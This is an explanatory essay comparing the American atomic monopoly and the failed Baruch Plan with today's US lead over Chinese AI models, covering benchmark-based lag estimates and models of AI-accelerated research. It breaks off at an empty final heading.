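# Why an AI lead differs from a nuclear monopoly for building security regimes

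## What the atomic monopoly was, and what an AI lead is

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The four years in between, when no other country had the weapon, are the American atomic monopoly. During that time American officials tried and failed to create a security regime for atomic energy, meaning a set of rules, inspections and institutions that several states accept to limit a shared danger. The episode now comes up often in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), because some people hope that the country with the best AI could succeed where the United States failed, by putting protective AI systems and international rules in place before its rivals caught up.

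### A small stockpile

The United States had few atomic bombs at the start of its monopoly. A little over a month after Hiroshima, the American air force asked for at least 123 and ideally 466. The country then had enough uranium and plutonium for one or two, according to the Nuclear Secrecy blog. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a compendium of American historical statistics, lists 6 bombs for 1945, 11 for 1946, 32 for 1947, 110 for 1948 and 235 for 1949. Other counts are lower. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, put the 1947 figure below 20. The disagreement hardly matters for 1946, the year of the negotiations, when the country had around ten bombs. These were not finished weapons. In the spring of 1947, the government probably had parts for about seven bombs and had fully assembled none.

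Almost nobody knew how many bombs the United States had. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put American atomic weapons under civilian control, asked, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" He added that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). The government released official figures for 1946 to 1961 only in 1993 (Norris, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, 2013).

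### The plans of 1944 to 1946

Proposals for international control of atomic weapons came before the bomb itself. In the summer of 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks before an arms race began. That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, recommended sharing scientific information with all countries and setting up international inspections. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that they expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most. By November 1945 Bush had developed their recommendations into a staged plan. Countries would first exchange basic science. A United Nations body would then begin inspections, while states gradually traded information about raw materials and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to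 peaceful uses only at the end.

James Byrnes, the secretary of state, took up a modified version in December. He had earlier been a hawk on the bomb, but Zaidi and Dafoe report that he changed course after realising that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with Moscow. His experience suggests that a monopoly doesn't necessarily bring bargaining power. Also in December, Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946.

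The Americans now needed a detailed proposal for the commission. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired a committee that included David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. A group of consultants under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, came up with most of the ideas. The committee finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in March 1946.

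Oppenheimer's group had concluded that inspection alone would not suffice, so it proposed international ownership. A new Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, run every plant that made material fit for bombs, and do the research on atomic explosives. States would keep the harmless work, such as ordinary research and running power plants on "denatured" fuel from the Authority. The consultants wrongly believed that this fuel could not be used in a bomb. The Authority would spread its plants across many countries so that no single state would hold all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs, material and factories in phases, but only after the Authority existed.

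Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as American delegate to the commission, presented a harder version on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), keeps the Authority and much of its monopoly over dangerous work. It also keeps an attractive feature of the original scheme, which is that if only the Authority may lawfully run a dangerous plant, seeing anyone else run one is an unambiguous danger signal, and nobody has to argue about what the plant is for.

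Baruch changed the plan to demand "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and to remove the veto in atomic matters. The United Nations Charter allowed punishment only if all five great powers agreed, so the Soviet Union could otherwise have blocked any penalty against itself. Baruch also left mining and refining largely to private industry. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once "an adequate system for control" was in effective operation. Before then, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Soviet Union would have had to open its resources to a survey, with no matching American disclosure at that point. They call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have walked away partway through the process after giving up little.

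Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a proposal that reversed the order. States would sign a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and they would destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any at the time. Violations would count as a crime against humanity, but each state would set the penalties in its own law. The veto would stay. Two committees under the Security Council would handle the exchange of atomic information and compliance with the treaty.

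The Americans wanted control first and disarmament afterwards, the Soviets wanted disarmament first, and neither side gave way. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was in practice a veto. The commission dissolved in 1949.

There is some reason to blame Baruch's terms for the failure, but better terms might well have failed too. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from Los Alamos, reports cautious Soviet interest in the Acheson-Lilienthal version and immediate rejection of Baruch's. Oppenheimer called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for the failure: conflicting interests around the world, mistrust that had been growing since early 1945, and an American administration that by mid-1946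 had given up hope of agreement and kept negotiating for propaganda. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Soviet physicists were meanwhile building a bomb with the help of secrets from Los Alamos spies. Zaidi and Dafoe also admit that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, and that this is a single case, whose outcome one large shock could have changed.

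### An AI lead

An AI lead is the margin, in months or in capability, by which one country's best AI systems are ahead of a rival's. The comparison is usually between frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. If country A's systems can first do a certain job in January and country B's in September, A's lead on that job is eight months. Measured in capability, A's lead is whatever its best system can do on a given day that B's best system can't.

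A lead can stay the same in months while the gap in capability changes. If capability grows at a steady rate *r* per month, a lead of *m* months is a capability gap of *r* × *m*. If progress doubles in speed and the lead stays at eight months, the gap between the two countries doubles too. An eight-month lead is therefore a poor measure of the gap unless we also know how fast capability is growing.

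A monopoly is a yes-or-no matter, and in 1946 the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb at all. A country that is behind in AI still has AI systems, possibly very good ones, and uses them while it catches up. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reserves the word "superpower" for a capability in which one party substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of the world, so at most one party can have it at a time. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) warns against confusing this with a "supercapability", an ability that is enormous by present standards but that several rivals may have at once. The atomic bomb was a superpower in roughly Bostrom's sense until 1949. Whether an AI lead is one depends on the task and the size of the gap.

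### Drexler's services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote his report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued against a view then common among people who worried about AI, in which one system improves itself until it becomes a superintelligent agent with its own goals. Drexler thought this view modeled AI too closely on human minds. He described AI systems as products of research and development that perform tasks. He used the word "service" for a task that a system does for someone in bounded time with bounded resources.

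Translation is his favourite example. A translator takes in text and puts out text. It would do this better with deep knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives, and it could in principle be superhuman at it, but it would still have no plans for the world.

Drexler argued that AI lets people automate one task after another, including the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing algorithms, choosing training settings and running tests. AI therefore speeds up AI research, and the technology improves faster and faster without any single system rewriting itself. Eventually AI services would cover nearly everything people want done, including developing new services. Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services, and in a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".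 Agents would still exist, but as products with bounded jobs. He thought generals and presidents would keep the big choices for themselves, because they don't want to give up power and because strategy unfolds slowly enough for a human to pick among good options.

Drexler's model is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and he assembled it from documents he wrote between 2016 and 2018. It still fits a general-purpose model that answers one request at a time, since Drexler defines a service by its task and leaves open what software performs it. It fits less well with a system that pursues a loosely worded goal for days on end. Drexler conceded that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, that bad actors could use the services, that someone could use them to build a dangerous agent, and that many services working together might start to behave like an agent nobody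 intended.

His answer to these dangers was to use the same technology for protection. A defensive AI service is an AI system whose job is to protect, for example by finding and repairing software flaws, monitoring compliance or detecting attacks. Drexler sketched how a society might prepare on a grand scale:

1. Highly capable AI systems play attackers and defenders against each other in simulation. The designers tilt the simulated physics towards the attackers and give the proposed defences a huge advantage in resources, so that whatever survives has a margin of safety.
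2. People deploy the winning defences, generously resourced, before the threat arrives.
3. Surveillance of physical activity puts an upper limit on what any untrustworthy party could be capable of.
4. Security systems use that limit to block threats, with the mildest measures that work.

He called the end state an AI-stable world, in which physical security would hold regardless of what hostile parties wanted. He set aside the questions of who would trust such a system and how the powerful would come to agree on it, and wrote that his sketch raised more questions than it could explore.

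### The hope

The hope is that a country with an AI lead can use defensive services to entrench both the defences and a set of common rules before rivals catch up. The leader would spend its months of advantage repairing software, building tools that detect attacks, and developing ways to check whether others keep their promises. It would deploy these widely at home and offer them abroad to states that accept the rules. By the time a rival's systems matched what the leader had a year earlier, the attacks those systems make possible would no longer work, and leaving the regime would mean losing its protection.

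Drexler wrote this as a plan for civilisation as a whole, not one country, to prepare for a future superintelligent agent. That preparation was "unopposed" because the agent did not yet exist. A rival state already exists and can object, copy or race, so anyone who applies Drexler's argument to great-power politics has to add an account of the rival, which his report doesn't contain.

The 1946 planners had a weaker version of the same idea. Baruch wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge, partly because inspectors who lag behind the science can't recognise misuse, and partly because he thought this lead would give the Authority power beyond its legal powers.

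### The nuclear analogy and its critics

How much can 1946 teach anyone about AI? Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history or nuclear policy for lessons about AI. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language papers and reports, and she sorted what she found into four problem areas:

- the early years of a transformative technology, where the Baruch Plan is the standard case;
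- international security and strategy, including a proposal to adapt nuclear deterrence so that rival powers hold each other's AI projects at risk of sabotage;
- international institutions, where the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, is the most frequent model and also takes the most criticism;
- domestic safety rules, which borrow from the regulation of nuclear power stations.

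Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which did more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from stopping other countries getting the weapons. If that generalises, agreement comes after a lead has gone. But this is an inference from two cases, and the Cold War had changed in many other ways between them.

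Critics of the analogy say the two technologies are too different. AI is software and hard to detect, private companies do most of the work, the technology develops quickly, experts disagree about its dangers, and it has many uses, while a nuclear weapon has one. Hatz accepts these differences but defends the analogy. She argues that scholars can borrow concepts such as deterrence and stability even if the technologies aren't closely similar, and that these concepts help them say precisely where AI departs from the nuclear case. Scholars can also learn what not to copy from nuclear policies that would fail for AI. And because serious people once proposed handing all dangerous atomic work to an international body, equally drastic proposals for AI look less absurd.

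This is a good defence of reading nuclear history, but it helps less in deciding whether a particular lesson transfers. Hatz also selected works that set out to draw lessons and engaged closely with a nuclear case, so her sample leans towards authors who already thought the comparison worth making. If a difference can yield as much insight as a similarity, one has to work out how each difference affects the task at hand.

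Zaidi and Dafoe list several conditions that had more to do with the period than with the technology. In 1946 a catastrophic war had just ended and atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, so few people needed persuading that the danger was real. The negotiating powers had been allies a year earlier, but their economic and political systems were incompatible and they knew little about each other.

Five further differences lie in the technology, and in how people make and use it:

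- AI can do some of the guarding. Baruch told the commission that against the atomic bomb "adequate defense does not exist", and the bomb itself could not inspect a factory or stop another bomb. An AI system can search for software flaws, watch for attacks and help check compliance.
- AI is useful for almost everything. In the 1940s the economic value of atomic energy was unclear, and only a few places in the world had any. AI is already at work across the economy, and governments and companies want more of it for reasons that have nothing to do with weapons.
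- People can copy AI. The model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, will run for anyone who has the file and enough chips. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which engineers call distillation. Every atomic bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium.
- AI spreads through markets. Governments paid for the early atomic programmes and kept the results secret. Private companies develop most AI, and they make their money by selling access to it, often across borders.
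- AI may speed up its own progress. A stock of bombs did nothing to help anyone design the next bomb. Drexler expects AI to automate more and more of AI research, and he thinks that steep acceleration, if it rests on tools that a leading group keeps to itself, could open wide gaps between that group and its competitors. He adds that automated research is also compatible with many independent groups staying in the race.

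## Estimating how long the lead will last

A country that hopes to build a security regime before its rivals catch up has to guess how much time it has. American generals, scientists and intelligence officers made this guess many times between 1945 and 1949, and almost all of them overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project and knew more about the work as a whole than anyone else. In the autumn of 1945 he gave three different estimates of how long another country would need to build an atomic bomb. The historian Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* traces how they lengthened. In September Groves told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need three years to master the science and five years of major effort to solve the industrial problems, or seven to ten years at a normal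 peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried and how little it cared about secrecy. In November he told the Senate that a completely secret Soviet project would probably take 15 to 20 years, and more likely 20.

Many physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war, thought well of them, and gave shorter estimates. Leo Szilard told Congress that the Soviet Union might need six years. In a 1946 essay, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz considered what any country would need to build a bomb: a reason to want one, scientists, industry, a starting point and uranium. They estimated that it would take five years, until 1951.

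In September 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told the secretary of defense that the Soviets might test a bomb as early as mid-1950 and would probably do so by mid-1953. They tested one eleven months later, almost four years before the CIA's probable date and most of a year before its earliest date.

Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates, and that the shorter ones were closer to the truth. Groves, an engineer, thought the factories were the hard part and knew that the United States had cornered nearly all the known uranium. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and admitted six years later that "This was a bad guess." Bush and Conant were exceptions. They were as well informed as anyone, but in 1944 they estimated three or four years, which was about right.

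### What went wrong

Part of the trouble was that forecasters meant different things by "having the bomb". This could mean understanding the physics, running a reactor, testing a device, owning a stockpile, or being able to hit an American city. These events can be years apart, and most forecasters didn't say which one they meant. Gordin calls this the problem of specification. The vagueness let people keep saying "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949, because they counted from a new starting point each time. The CIA's two dates fit this habit: mid-1950 is five years after the first American test, and mid-1953 is about five years after the memorandum. A number that many informed people repeat sounds like a finding, even if their reasons for it contradict each other.

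Secrecy also kept American agencies from pooling what they knew, and each could find data to suit its interests. The air force, which would deliver American bombs, preferred early dates for the first Soviet bomb, and the navy preferred late ones. The United States had no agents on the ground in the Soviet Union. Soviet spying at Los Alamos was secret, so none of the forecasts allowed for it explicitly. Groves knew more about the spying than the other forecasters but apparently left it out too.

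The obstacles Groves listed were real, and they slowed the Soviet project most. But he had estimated what a ruined economy could manage under ordinary conditions, and Stalin could starve the civilian economy, strip factories from Central and Eastern Europe, and ignore the protests. On this account, the physicists' estimates were closer partly by luck, because they had concentrated on the science, the one part of the project that terror could not speed up.

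The record of forecasting how long the American nuclear monopoly would last is discouraging because the question was easy. The Americans had to watch one adversary and one technology, which they had already built themselves. Still, bad forecasts are easy to explain in hindsight, and Bethe and Seitz missed by only about two years.

### How far behind Chinese models are

People estimating the AI lead have a large advantage over the CIA of 1948 because they can examine the rival's product. Most of China's leading AI companies publish their best systems as open-weight models, which anyone can download, so an American government laboratory can run a Chinese model on its own servers and test it beside American ones.

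The usual estimate of the AI lead also differs in kind from the earlier nuclear estimates. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader's models were as good as the rival's are today, from a forward-looking gap, the time the rival will need to match the leader's current models. Groves and the CIA were forecasting the forward-looking gap. Nearly every published figure for AI is for the backward-looking gap, so it involves measurement and much less guessing.

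The best-known estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that built V4, had written in its technical report that it trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), in which three fellows discuss that report, puts the gap at seven months.

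Other estimates from 2026 mostly fall between these:

- Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.
- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. That makes six months, although in cyber skills it matched a model only four months old.
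- 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, across dozens of tests.
- ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven, and about double that if Chinese companies could not follow in America's tracks.
- Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, says two to three months in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper.

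The newest estimate suggests a longer lag. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote on 27 November 2026 that the gap could reach nine months, and cited an Epoch estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August model.

Public opinion about the lead has shifted much more than these figures have. In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day. K3 ranked third in the world on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that K3 had fallen to ninth by mid-September because four American companies had released new models. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, changed his mind even faster. In June he estimated the American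 lead at six to nine months. Within weeks he was calling GLM-5.2 "as good as" the models OpenAI and Anthropic were then selling, according to The Next Web (2026).

Some of this movement comes from the timing of releases, which happen every few weeks or months. The gap looks smallest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out and grows again when American companies release new models. A single measurement from July or September 2026 would be misleading. A three-year average, like Epoch's, is a safer guide, though it is less informative about the current gap.

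### Turning scores into months

CAISI treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The technique is a form of item response theory, which comes from the design of exams for people. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the capabilities of models and the difficulties of tasks by finding the values that best explain which models solved which tasks. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. For V4, CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, a model with 400 extra points has ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored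 1260.

The lag in months comes from a graph of these scores against release dates, with one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. A simple cross-check is that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old at the time.

The main complaint is about the choice of tests. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a popular thread on the programming forum Hacker News in which users called the evaluation "a hit piece", because two of its nine benchmarks are not public and outsiders think these count unfairly against open-weight models. Outsiders cannot rerun a private test. V4 did trail GPT-5.5 by more on the non-public tests. It scored within three points of GPT-5.5 on three public mathematics competitions, but 44% against 78% on PortBench, a private test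 of translating programs into another programming language, and 46% against 79% on a semi-private set of abstract puzzles.

CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and didn't pick them for their results. Keeping a test private also makes sense, because questions from public benchmarks tend to end up in training data, where a model can learn the answers. V4 also did badly on a public set of cyber challenges, 32% against 71%, although CAISI had to estimate the 32% from a subset of the tasks. On balance, the critics have shown that the estimated lead depends on the choice of tests, but not that CAISI chose the wrong ones. An American agency and a Chinese company both have an interest in the result, which is one more reason to consider the whole range from three to eight months.

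A more basic weakness is that the method gives each model a single number, when the size of the gap can depend heavily on the index used. scaling01 measured K3's backward-looking gap on two indexes in the same week. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, where agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, which takes the difficulty of each benchmark into account. The Epoch figure rests on a preliminary score that scaling01 computed from partial results, so it could change, but probably not by enough to close the difference.

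None of these methods can account for models that a company hasn't released. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber skills, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it. Lags measured from release dates leave out those weeks. Chinese companies may be holding models back too. Gordin points out that today's forecasters face secrecy much like that which misled people in the 1940s, except that companies now keep most of the secrets.

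### Why months and percentages disagree

Published percentages make the American lead over China in AI look nearly gone. According to China Daily, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the best American model was 2.7% ahead in March and that the gap had "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the gap at 15% early in the year and 9% in May. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives the firm's figure for June. The figure fell to 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, that number is based on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4.

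These numbers are compatible with a lag of six or eight months. One reason is that test scores have a ceiling. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above V4 on the scale described above, which means about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. Suppose both models sit three imaginary tests, each made of equally hard tasks:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 43% | 38 points |
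| Middling | 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| Easy | 95% | 99.6% | 4.6 points |

The underlying gap is the same in every row, but the gap in scores almost vanishes on the easy test because the stronger model is already near the maximum. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so their gaps are less extreme, though the mathematics competitions show the effect clearly.

El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek and the evaluation company Vals AI had seven American and Chinese models each build a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly. K3's cost $11.91 to build and Anthropic's Fable 5's cost $48.99. Someone who needs a site like this can reasonably conclude that any difference in quality between the models isn't worth the extra money.

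Percentages also depend on where a scale puts its zero. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.2 scores 152.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2, also from December 2025, scores 144.6, which is 5% lower. But GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 125.8, only 17% below GPT-5.2, and that understates how much better the newer model is. Dividing the gap in points by the speed of progress gives a more sensible estimate. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 7.4 points between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 equal about six months of progress.

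Even this conversion from points to months is approximate. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models from any country with the best closed models, and finds that since January 2026 the open models have lagged by 8 points and four months on average. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap should equal almost seven months. The mismatch probably arises because progress comes in bursts, so models can gain many points in a few months.

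For a government planning a security regime, months are a better measure of the lead than percentage gaps on tests. The dangerous abilities are the ones only the newest models have, and they involve hard tasks that saturated tests can't detect. Percentage gaps on everyday tasks still matter to a leading state that wants to attract other states with its AI services. Michael Horowitz, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that cheap, open, second-best models can spread faster than the best ones, especially in poorer countries.

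### Forecasting forwards again

If Chinese models now match the best American models from six months ago, they may still need more than six months to match today's best. scaling01 estimated when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Extending the trend for Chinese models as a group gives March 2027, eleven months after the announcement. Extending the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies gives late December 2026, a little under nine months after it. Both are well above K3's gap of about five months at its release. The forecast relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview and on straight lines through a few dozen models, so the range is wide, from under seven months to over fourteen.

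Estimates of an AI lead can repeat the mistakes made in estimating the nuclear monopoly. "Catching up" can mean equalling a model on public tests, equalling it on private ones, or being able to run an equal model for millions of users. In April 2026 DeepSeek had a model within months of the frontier but, by its own admission, too few chips to serve it to most customers. Extrapolating from a trend also means assuming that the rival will keep trying about as hard as before. Groves assumed something similar about the Soviet Union. If the Chinese government put far more money and chips into one project, estimates based on today's trends could prove as useless as his.

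### The lead beside the length of negotiations

The atomic monopoly lasted 49 months, from 16 July 1945 to 29 August 1949. An AI lead of 6.5 months, in the middle of the current estimates, is 13% of that. If the Soviet Union had been only 6.5 months behind, it would have tested its bomb at the end of January 1946. The General Assembly set up the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that same month. Acheson's committee had not yet finished its report, and Baruch's speech was more than four months away.

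| Interval | Months |
|---|---|
| Estimated American lead in AI | about 6.5 |
| Baruch's speech to the commission's vote (June to December 1946) | about 6 |
| First American test to Baruch's speech | 11 |
| Stalin's agreement to a commission to the commission's vote | about 12 |
| First American test to first Soviet test | 49 |
| 1945 to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 | about 144 |

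The commission considered the American plan for as long as an entire AI lead and failed to agree on it. Creating an agency took twelve years, about 22 times as long as the lead, and the agency was much weaker than the Authority Baruch had proposed.

A fair objection to this comparison is that the Soviet test ended the American monopoly for good, whereas by the time a Chinese company matches an American model, the Americans have a better one. According to Epoch AI's figures, the lag has been at least four months since 2023. A leader can therefore stay six months ahead for years, and could negotiate from that position throughout.

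This is true, and it helps with bargaining, but it helps much less with any particular danger. If a new American model can do something alarming in January, a Chinese model could do it too roughly 6.5 months later, and if that model is open-weight, so could anyone with enough chips. A treaty that took a year to negotiate would come into force after the rival already had the systems it was meant to govern.

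When the commission voted in December 1946, the United States still had 32 months of monopoly left, and it got no agreement in that time. The length of the lead was not what stopped the talks, so a longer AI lead wouldn't guarantee success. Nor does anyone seem to know how long a lead would have to be. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they are ahead, so their lead limits how many extra months they can spend on safety. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington "How far ahead is far ahead?" and getting no clear answer. The policies she saw implied that a bigger lead was always better.

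If the lead is short and nobody knows how long it needs to be, the leader could start negotiating before the dangerous system exists. Bohr asked Roosevelt to do this in the summer of 1944, a year before the first atomic bomb test.

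## Judging whether the lead will widen by itself

The American stockpile grew every year from 1945 to 1949, but a larger stockpile didn't help anyone design better bombs. The extra bombs also didn't make it harder for Soviet physicists to build and test a working bomb, as the Americans had done in July 1945.

An AI system can help build its successor. Many technologies feed back into their own design to some extent. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. Its 22 authors, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, think AI may differ in how much of the work it takes over. Better chips speed up some steps in chip design, whereas AI systems are replacing people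 in more and more of the tasks that make up AI research.

If that happened first in the leading country, its lead could grow without any new decision by its government. A government that expects this would plan a security regime very differently from one that expects to stay six or seven months ahead.

### A constant lag can hide a growing gap

Suppose capability doubles every *d* months, and a rival follows the same path *L* months behind. The leader has had *L/d* more doublings, so its capability divided by the rival's is

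ratio = 2^(L/d)

This needs a measure of capability for which doubling makes sense. One candidate is the length of the tasks that a model completes in half its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR, a research organisation that measures this, put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the most its current tasks can measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a recent doubling time of roughly four months. The table uses a lag of 6.5 months and a leader whose best system manages 16-hour tasks.

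| Doubling time | Ratio | Rival's task length |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.8 | 9 hours |
| 4 months | 3.1 | 5 hours |
| 2 months | 9.5 | 1.7 hours |
| 1 month | 91 | 11 minutes |

The lag is the same in every row. A ratio of three in task length doesn't mean three times the military power, but it matters if some dangerous or protective job takes between five and sixteen hours. An OpenAI paper on AI and international security is partly about such thresholds, where a new capability would upset deterrence.

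When the leader's progress speeds up, the ratio between the length of tasks its AI can do and the length the rival's can do grows gradually. Suppose the leader's doubling time falls from four months to two, starting today. In 6.5 months the leader goes from 16-hour tasks to 152-hour tasks, while the rival, still doubling every four months, goes from 5 hours to 16. If the rival can then speed up as the leader did, it stays 6.5 months behind and the ratio stays at 9.5. If it can't, it needs another 13 months to reach 152 hours. By then its lag has doubled, and the ratio is still rising.

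These two futures look identical for the first 6.5 months. In both, the rival keeps its old pace and its backward-looking gap stays at 6.5 months. The usual estimates of the lead would therefore be late to show an acceleration, and would not show whether the rival could accelerate too until 6.5 months had passed.

The evidence that the American lead is already widening is mixed. Discussing DeepSeek V4 in April 2026, Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested that the lead may be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models. His colleague Michael Horowitz warned against assuming that the American advantage sustains itself. Comparisons of open-weight and closed models, a rough proxy for the lead because the best open models are mostly Chinese, also give conflicting results. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute,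 a British government body, describes a gap that narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows the best closed model's advantage growing from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026.

### The threshold of one

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to examine whether AI research could speed itself up. "Recursive self-improvement" is the common name for AI that improves AI, but because people use it loosely, the paper uses a narrower term, "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI progress keeps getting faster even if nobody adds more people, chips or data.

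The model tracks *A*, the efficiency of AI algorithms. If *A* doubles, a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Research effort, *R*, produces improvements in *A*. In the simplest version,

improvement in *A* = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that twice the effort yields less than twice the discoveries. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become as people use up the easy ones. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

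growth rate of *A* = R^λ / A^β

If effort stays constant and β is above zero, progress slows as *A* rises. This is normal in fields such as agriculture and semiconductors, where keeping a steady pace has required more and more researchers.

The return to research effort, *r*, is λ/β. In the long run, *A* doubles *r* times for every doubling of *R*. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that *R* grows in proportion to *A* because better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with *A* only if λ is larger than β, meaning *r* is above one. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, *r* is 1.2 and every doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by 7%. With β = 0.75, *r* is 0.8 and every doubling lowers the growth rate by 10%, so the acceleration does not last.

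Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied the history of three subfields of AI research and found central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research, *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the work, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. Capability would then double every twelve days. For a lag of 6.5 months, the formula would give a ratio of almost 78,000, which is too large to mean much.

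### How scarce chips could hold it back

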